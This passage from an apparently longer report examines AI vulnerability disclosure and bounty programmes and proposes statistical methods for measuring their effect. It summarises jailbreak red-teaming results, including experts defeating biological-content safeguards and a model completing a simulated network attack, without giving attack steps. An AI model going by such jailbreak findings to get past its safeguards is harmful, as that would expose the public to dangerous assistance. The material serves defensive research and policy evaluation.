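Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track content problems through a separate reporting route and share data with outside researchers. They don't argue that vendors should put all such problems in scope. Tracking these problems and sharing the data could reveal a pattern, such as a model that repeatedly gives one group worse advice, without requiring a security team to treat every bad answer as a vulnerability.

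### Safeguards that take longer to defeat

The AI Security Institute has the clearest measurement of improving safeguards. It tested two leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, to see how long an expert needed to get answers to forbidden biological questions with a universal jailbreak. The expert needed 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

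The institute's comparison of two systems measures the effort needed to defeat a safeguard, not how often anyone does so or how much harm follows. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, including the second of these two. It doesn't name the two systems, so they may come from different companies. If they do, the difference in effort doesn't show that either company improved. Progress was much weaker outside biology, and some recent systems still failed against basic, widely available jailbreaks.

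A safeguard that attackers can eventually defeat may still reduce harm by delaying them. The institute describes an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know AI has a dangerous capability but attackers can't yet use it cheaply. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare.

The AI Security Institute attributes the progress to safety training, real-time monitoring, and greater efforts to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. Outsiders' reports may have contributed to those efforts, but so did the companies' own staff and the institute, which works directly with developers and doesn't depend on their public reporting policies. A new training method could have produced the same improvement without any reports.

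In the weakest cases, a lack of information wasn't the main obstacle to fixing flaws. The expert who needed 10 minutes used a flaw that was already public. FAR.AI found that every weakness in Grok and Gemini belonged to a known class, and that other developers had already deployed defences. More reports of the same kind would probably achieve little unless they also put pressure on the company to act.

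The two companies whose models withstood FAR.AI's attacks, OpenAI and Anthropic, both pay for some universal jailbreaks through private programmes. Google's public AI bounty excludes jailbreaks. Four models are too few to show that the payments made models safer, and the causation could run the other way. A company whose model has hundreds of easily found jailbreaks would face a large bill if it paid $35,000 for each, so it may wait until its safeguards are strong before it offers a reward.

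A company could use bounties to compare two versions of a safeguard by offering the same questions and reward for both. Fewer successful entries against the new version would suggest that it was harder to defeat, but only if equally skilled people spent as much time on it. Records of attacks on AI products with CVE entries come closer to measuring harm, but they omit undetected attacks, and a jailbreak that helps someone plan a crime may leave no trace in the product's security records. Recorded attacks could also fall because monitoring improved or attackers chose other targets.

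Stronger safeguards also don't guarantee less harm if models become more dangerous at the same time. For example, if better safeguards halve the number of successful jailbreaks but each one enables three times as much damage, total harm rises by 50%. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) covers a simulated attack on a company's network that took the AI Security Institute five months to build and prepare. With no safeguards and no human defenders, GPT-6.2 Astra completed the test in just over five hours.

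### Harms the norms can cause

A disclosure window can hurt users when a system does harm without being attacked. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 people a day dangerous advice about their medication, and a public warning would lead half of them to ask a pharmacist instead. If a researcher waits 60 days for the developer to respond before warning the public, 300 people will receive advice they could have avoided. Transluce allows for this risk by handling behavioural flaws case by case.

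If researchers publish every detail, the developer may block only the inputs it has seen. Transluce therefore reserves the right to withhold some inputs to test the fix. This makes its report slightly less useful to the developer but gives the public a more reliable test result.

Payment may also steer researchers towards the flaws companies want to hear about. A specialist who could earn $50,000 for a biological jailbreak has little financial reason to spend months studying whether a chatbot harms teenagers. No published study appears to measure how much bounties redirect AI research. Some of the steering is sensible, since a biological attack could kill many people. But the AI Security Institute found that the same model could take much less time to jailbreak in other areas than in biology, so concentrating on one danger can leave others poorly defended.

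Private programmes can also hide serious problems from people who need to know about them. A company may pay for a report, decide that a full fix is too expensive, and withhold permission to publish. Its customers then can't judge whether to keep using the product, and other developers may never learn that they share the flaw.

Anonymous test results have a similar drawback, because buyers can't use them to compare products. FAR.AI avoided this by publishing a ranking that named all four companies. It told them about its findings privately first, and removed details from the ranking that could help attackers.

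## How an effect could be measured

To test a disclosure policy, researchers need a measure for each step between publishing the policy and reducing harm, and a comparison that shows what would have happened without the policy. The methods exist, but developers hold most of the data. The US government came close to such a test when it ordered federal agencies to publish disclosure policies, but the agencies only had to start reporting figures after the policies were due.

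### A measure for each step

Most of the measures are fractions, and the denominator is usually harder to obtain than the numerator.

| Step | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Researchers who name the right route for a described flaw | All researchers surveyed who test such systems |
| Reporting | Flaws that outsiders report to the developer | Flaws that outsiders find |
| Acknowledgement | Reports that get a reply from a person within a week | Valid reports sent |
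| Remediation | Days until half of the accepted flaws have a fix | Accepted flaws, including those still open |
| Lasting repair | Fixes that still hold on a retest with new variants | All fixes retested |
| Harm | Successful attacks that use the flaw | Units of use, such as a million conversations |

Researchers' awareness of reporting routes is the easiest effect to measure. A survey can describe a flaw and ask respondents where they would report it, which tests more than asking whether they have heard of a policy. Longpre and colleagues didn't give the percentage of researchers who were unaware of the existing routes, so a later survey couldn't use their work as a baseline to show whether awareness had risen.

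*PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) suggests that studies record the dates of the first private report, the acknowledgement, the accepted reproduction, the patch, the public advisory and the CVE entry. These dates show which steps are slow. A vendor that takes 50 days to reproduce a flaw and five to patch it needs better triage, while one that reproduces flaws quickly but patches them slowly needs more engineers. The paper also recommends recording how much work human reviewers do, since a policy that speeds up replies by exhausting the staff may not last.

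The retest should happen at least twice, once after the fix and again after the developer releases its next model. If 18 of 20 fixes hold at first but only 12 hold in the new model, the share still fixed drops from 90% to 60%.

Attacks should be measured as a rate because AI use is growing quickly. Suppose a developer detects 50 successful attacks in a year with one billion conversations, and 80 the next year with two billion. Detected attacks have risen by 60%, but the rate has fallen from 50 to 40 per billion conversations. The developer also has to keep its detection methods the same, or the measured rate will change when its monitoring does.

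### Why a count of reports misleads

Although the number of reports is easy to publish, it is hard to interpret. It can rise because the product has more flaws, more people are testing it, rewards are higher or people are sending more worthless reports. It can also fall because a policy is working and fixes have left fewer flaws to find.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA runs a platform through which researchers can report flaws to federal agencies. According to CISA's *VDP Platform Annual Report* (2023), agencies received on average 67 more reports in the quarter after joining than in the quarter before, but only 15 more valid ones.

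Even the 15 valid reports don't measure the effect of having a policy, because joining the platform also put an agency's policy in front of researchers already on the platform and gave the agency free help with triage. The Department of Labor said its policy "hardly received any (researcher) attention" before it joined. That is one testimonial in a report that promotes the platform, but it suggests that publishing a policy achieves little if researchers don't see it.

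Bugcrowd, which sorts the platform's reports, counted 1,094 valid vulnerabilities in 2023 and called this an 82% increase on 2022. But the 82% appears to be growth in the running total, which can never fall. That total was 1,330 for the 18 months from the platform's launch in July 2021 to the end of 2022. Valid reports per month rose from about 74 to 91, or 23%.

Over 2023, the number of participating agencies rose from 40 to 51. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the platform ended the year with 3,246 researchers, more than 1,700 of whom had joined that year. More agencies and more researchers could easily explain a 23% rise, even if each researcher was no more willing to report than before.

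A fairer measure would be the number of distinct, valid reports per 100 hours of testing. Platforms rarely know how long people spend testing, but they could ask a random sample of their researchers, including those who found nothing.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

To judge whether outsiders report most of a system's flaws, it helps to know how many flaws it has. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then make a second catch and see how many carry a mark. The same method can estimate the number of flaws in a system using two teams of testers.

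Suppose team A finds 60 flaws in an email assistant and team B, working independently, finds 40. They have 12 in common. Team B has found 12 of team A's 60 flaws, or 20%. If it has also found 20% of all the flaws, its 40 flaws imply a total of 200. In general, the estimate is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each team found and *m* is the number they share. Together, the teams have found 88 different flaws, so about 112 remain unseen. If outsiders have reported 30 flaws to the developer, that is 34% of the 88 known flaws but only 15% of the estimated total.

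The estimate is rough because the overlap is only 12. A common version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives 191, with a 95% interval from about 120 to 265. The interval accounts only for chance variation and assumes the method's other conditions hold.

The most doubtful condition is that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose the assistant has 100 easy flaws and 400 hard ones. Team A finds 40 easy flaws and 20 hard ones, and team B finds 30 easy and 10 hard. By chance, they should share about 12 easy flaws and fewer than one hard flaw. The formula again gives about 200 flaws instead of the true 500, because both teams tend to find the same easy ones.

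Teams that use the same tools will also find too many of the same flaws, which makes the estimate of the total too low. Teams with different specialities, such as one that tests in English and one that tests in Korean, may find few of the same flaws and produce an estimate that is far too high. A study can reduce these errors by using more than two teams and making separate estimates for flaws that are easy to find and flaws that are hard to find.

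Someone must also decide when two findings are the same flaw. If a lenient reviewer counted 24 matches in the example instead of 12, the estimate would halve to 100. The method is therefore unsuitable for jailbreaks in general, because people can reword them endlessly. It suits systems that can fail in a limited number of ways, such as an assistant's permissions to read, send and delete messages. The developer also has to keep the same version running until both teams finish.

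The result is a count of the flaws that exist, not of those that outsiders have found and kept to themselves. To study reporting, researchers would still have to ask testers what they found, perhaps anonymously, and compare their answers with the developer's records.

### Counting flaws that are still open

An average repair time usually leaves out flaws that the vendor hasn't fixed. By the end of 2022, CISA's platform had 1,330 valid reports, and agencies had fixed 1,119 of the flaws. CISA puts the average time to remediation at 38 days, but the other 211 flaws had no repair time to include, and they may have been open for anywhere from a week to a year.

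Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can include flaws that are still open. Each one counts as having lasted at least as long as it was observed. Suppose a vendor accepts ten reports and fixes five of the flaws, after 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 days. The other five are still open after being observed for 30, 50, 90, 90 and 90 days.

| Day | Open and still under observation | Fixed that day | Estimated share still open |
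|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 20 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 40 | 7 | 1 | 69% |
| 60 | 5 | 1 | 55% |
| 80 | 4 | 1 | 41% |

On each day with a fix, the study multiplies the previous share by the fraction of observed flaws that stayed open. On day 40, for example, six of the seven stayed open, so the share falls from 80% to 69%. It drops below half on day 80, which makes the median repair time 80 days. The average for the five fixed flaws is only 42 days.

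The method assumes that flaws the study loses track of are fixed at the same rate as the rest. That assumption fails if a vendor stops answering questions about the flaws that are hardest to fix. An AI developer may also withdraw a model before fixing its flaw. Counting the withdrawal as a fix would reward a developer for replacing models quickly, even if the new model had the same flaw. A study should record withdrawal as a separate outcome and retest the flaw in the replacement.

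### Comparing vendors as they adopt policies

Vendors published their AI policies at different times, so researchers can compare those that have just adopted one with those that haven't yet. Suppose the share of reported flaws fixed within 90 days rises from 30% to 45% after early adopters publish their policies, and from 25% to 33% over the same period at vendors without one. Eight of the adopters' 15 percentage points of improvement might have happened without a policy, which leaves an estimated effect of seven points.

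Piao and colleagues have already collected many of the dates. They counted fifteen policies that first included AI vulnerabilities in 2024, and seven companies that first addressed them in the first eight months of 2025. They suggest that future studies compare how different policies affect reporting and remediation.

The comparison assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the policies. The main threat to this assumption is that a vendor may publish a policy in the same month that it hires a security team, and the team could be what causes the improvement. A policy's effect may also grow over time, so it is safer to compare later adopters with vendors that haven't yet adopted a policy than with early adopters.

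*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses two checks that a policy study could borrow. It examines whether access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, changed companies' vulnerability records, with Chinese firms as the comparison group. The first check found no difference between the two groups' trends in the months before access. The second used a false launch date a year earlier and found no effect, as expected if the method works. A change in China's disclosure rules could have confounded the results, so the study also looked for one around the launch and found no evidence of it.

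This design needs no experiment, but it needs vendors' private records. Those records can identify researchers who reported flaws in confidence, or reveal which companies have serious unfixed flaws. Whoever runs the study would have to remove names and delay publishing some results.

### Sending one flaw to many vendors

When every vendor receives the same report, differences in their responses can't be due to how well it was written. The Trojan Source and Whisper Leak disclosures worked roughly this way, but neither was designed to test policies. Whisper Leak, for instance, doesn't give a result for every provider that was notified.

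A study designed to measure the effect would list the vendors and their policies in advance, send the reports on the same day and retest every product on fixed dates. It could also randomly assign half of the vendors to receive the report at their security address and half at their address for model behaviour, or give a random half a 45-day deadline and the rest a 90-day one. Random assignment would show the effect of the address or the deadline, but not of the policy itself, because vendors chose their own policies.

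Comparing vendors with and without policies assumes that the flaw is equally serious and equally hard to fix for all of them. Whisper Leak shows that this assumption can fail, since some providers already had partial protection. Vendors may also copy one another's fixes or wait for a shared supplier to act. The study would need several different kinds of flaw, because one can't represent them all.

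Researchers can't ethically leave some vendors uninformed to create a control group, because that would leave those vendors' users exposed. They also shouldn't report made-up flaws to see how vendors react, because fake reports take up the time of triage staff who handle real ones.

### Randomising the wording of a policy

A survey experiment could isolate the effect of a legal safe harbour. All the researchers read about the same imaginary flaw at the same imaginary company, but a random half see a policy with a safe harbour and the other half see one without. They then say whether they would report the flaw, publish it or stay silent. Varying the payment as well could show whether the safe harbour matters more when there is no reward.

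Because participants are randomly assigned a policy to read, the two groups should be alike in everything else. But participants must predict their own behaviour. Someone may say they would report a flaw because it sounds responsible, then give up partway through the paperwork. Recruiting through bounty platforms would make this worse, because people there already report flaws.

Survey results can also depend heavily on which questions are asked. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020) cites a US government survey in which more than nine in ten researchers wanted some deadline for fixing a flaw. Yet of those who expected a timeline, only 18% thought vendors should stick to it regardless of the bug's circumstances. A survey that asked only whether researchers support deadlines would not show how few of them want those deadlines to be unconditional.

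A developer could get better evidence by varying its real reporting page and recording who completes a report. It shouldn't withhold legal protection from a random half of researchers, because they could then face lawsuits that the other half would avoid. It could protect everyone and vary only how prominently the page explains the protection, which would measure the effect of knowing about a safe harbour. Researchers who take a survey about an imaginary company should learn at the end that the protection was imaginary too.

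### Before and after a legal or conference mandate

A government or conference can require disclosure even from people who don't want it. This avoids a problem with voluntary policies, which the most responsible vendors may adopt first. Researchers can project the earlier trend past the date of the mandate and compare the projection with what happened.

This method assumes that the trend would have continued without the norm. The main threat is another change at about the same time, such as a new AI tool that finds more flaws or a new form that records them differently. Organisations may also prepare before the deadline, which makes the effect seem to start too early. A conference study would need vendors' records as well as papers. Those records could reveal which authors told nobody about the flaws they found, so a study should publish totals rather than names.

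Organisations don't always comply with mandates. Dutch public bodies at every level must have a disclosure procedure, yet half of the municipalities that van Hove and colleagues studied had no policy. Suppose a new mandate leads half of the affected organisations to adopt a policy, and each of those fixes ten percentage points more of its flaws. The average across all affected organisations then rises by only five points. Comparing only the organisations that complied would give a larger figure, but those organisations may already have been improving.

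### The US directive on disclosure policies

CISA's Binding Operational Directive 20-01, issued on 2 September 2020, required civilian federal agencies to publish a disclosure policy by 1 March 2021. Each policy had to accept anonymous reports, promise no legal action over good-faith research and state what researchers may test. Agencies could ask researchers to wait a reasonable time before publishing, but could not otherwise stop them.

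Agencies had to expand the scope in stages, adding at least one internet-accessible system or service every 90 days from June 2021 and covering all of them by September 2022. Researchers could therefore compare systems that entered the scope early with those that entered late in the same agency, which would hold the agency's staff and budget constant. But agencies chose the order, and CISA advised them to begin with systems that mattered to their work and had a fair number of users. Such systems probably attract more testers anyway.

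The directive also created good outcome measures. Agencies must report ten figures each quarter, including the number of reports, the number of valid ones, and the median times to reply, validate and fix. They also report the median age of valid flaws still open and how many of these are older than 90 days. With these last two figures, readers can spot an agency that has a short median fix time because it fixes easy flaws quickly and ignores the rest.

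However, agencies only had to start reporting these figures about nine months after the directive, three months after their policies were due to be public. Many had no formal way to receive reports before then, so there may be few older records to recover. Every agency the directive covered also had the same deadlines, so there is no similar group without a mandate to compare them with. State governments are a possible comparison, though their systems and budgets differ.

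No published study appears to estimate the directive's effect. The platform's figures describe agencies that joined a service, and the directive set no deadline for fixing flaws, so even a good study of it would reveal little about deadlines. CISA estimates that a data breach through any one of the 1,119 repaired flaws could have cost $4.35 million, the average cost of a breach in 2022. If attackers would have caused such a breach through one in a thousand of those flaws, the expected saving would be $4,350 per flaw, but nobody knows the real proportion.

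The effect of a newer directive, BOD 26-04, should be easier to measure because an earlier directive had already required federal agencies to report the state of their vulnerabilities, automatically or by hand every two weeks. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) explains that BOD 26-04 replaced fixed repair deadlines for these agencies with a system that puts high-risk vulnerabilities first and defers low-risk ones. Researchers should be able to use the reports to compare repair times before and after the change. The directive covers how agencies patch their own systems, not how they treat outside researchers, but a future disclosure mandate could also be issued after reporting has begun.

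### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU and introduces its duties in two stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products to the authorities. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. From 11 December 2027, they must also have a coordinated disclosure policy.

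The gap gives researchers 15 months of records on exploited vulnerabilities before disclosure policies become compulsory. If exploited vulnerabilities per product then fell faster among manufacturers that had no policy before, that would be some of the best evidence yet that policies reduce harm. The reporting duty itself has no similar baseline, since manufacturers didn't have to report exploited vulnerabilities under the Act before September.

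Several things could spoil the comparison. Other security requirements in the Act begin on the same day as the policy requirement, so a fall in attacks might come from safer products. Manufacturers may publish policies well before the deadline. Many sell the same product worldwide, so customers outside the EU are not a clean comparison group. The notifications are also confidential, so outside researchers would depend on the authorities to release totals or grant access.

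The Act more clearly covers an email assistant sold as software than a model that people use only through a website, and a jailbreak that produces harmful text may not count as a vulnerability under a cybersecurity law. There seem to be no published results on either duty. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026) studies coordinated disclosure in Germany as the new EU rules arrive, and may give later researchers a starting point for that country.

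### How many reports a study needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether a policy raises the share of reported flaws that vendors fix from 30% to 45%. They want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the study's power), and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if it isn't. The number of reports needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

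The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.30 and *p*₂ = 0.45, the result is 7.84 × 0.4575 ÷ 0.0225, or about 160 reports in each group. A study the size of the Dutch one, with 44 municipalities in each group, would reliably detect a rise from 30% only if the rate reached almost 60%.

The 160 reports must also be independent. Ten reports to one vendor depend on the same staff and budget, so their outcomes tend to be similar, and they provide less information than ten reports to ten vendors. Statisticians measure this similarity with a number, *ρ*, which is 0 if reports to the same vendor are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all have the same outcome. With *k* reports per vendor, the required number of reports is multiplied by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*. The table assumes ten reports per vendor.

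| Similarity within a vendor (*ρ*) | Reports per group | Vendors per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 304 | 31 |
| 0.3 | 592 | 60 |

Sending more reports to the same vendors helps only up to a point. If *ρ* is 0.3, the study needs at least 48 vendors in each group, however many reports each one receives. In the survey by Piao and colleagues, only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws. A study of AI policies would therefore need to include almost every vendor that has such a policy, or it could detect only large effects. Nobody has published a value of *ρ* for AI vendors, so a small pilot study should estimate it first.

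### The data that exist and the data that are missing

Researchers already have good information about the policies. Piao and colleagues have published their list of vendors, the policy documents, their coding and the script for collecting older versions, so anyone could extend the data beyond August 2025. The dataset shows what each vendor promised and when, but not what happened to individual reports. It also can't show the scope of the ten private programmes the survey found.

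Incident databases cover some of the harm, though mostly the kind that attracts public attention. CVE records give publication dates for vulnerabilities, and the US National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores, types of weakness and affected products. They often lack the date of the private report, and many jailbreaks may never receive a CVE number. Coverage also varies by country. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* examined 2,099 vulnerabilities in Chinese firms' products, of which 122 appeared only in China's own database and not in CVE records.

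Developers could fill the largest gap by publishing one anonymous line for each report. Each line would give the type of flaw, the dates of the main steps, the decision, the kind of fix and the result of the latest retest. Developers would also need to publish dated versions of their policies, the number of people testing under them, and enough usage data to calculate attack rates. None of this requires them to reveal how an attack works. Developers that consider this too sensitive could begin with quarterly totals like those US agencies send to CISA.

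If these figures were published, developers would have an incentive to improve them without improving their systems. For example, a developer could appear to fix nearly every valid report by rejecting the difficult ones as invalid. To detect this, an outside reviewer could check a random sample of rejected reports each year and publish how many should have been accepted.

Even complete records from every developer would leave out flaws that researchers never reported. Covering those would require surveying the same researchers before and after a policy change about what they had found, what they had reported and why they had withheld the rest.
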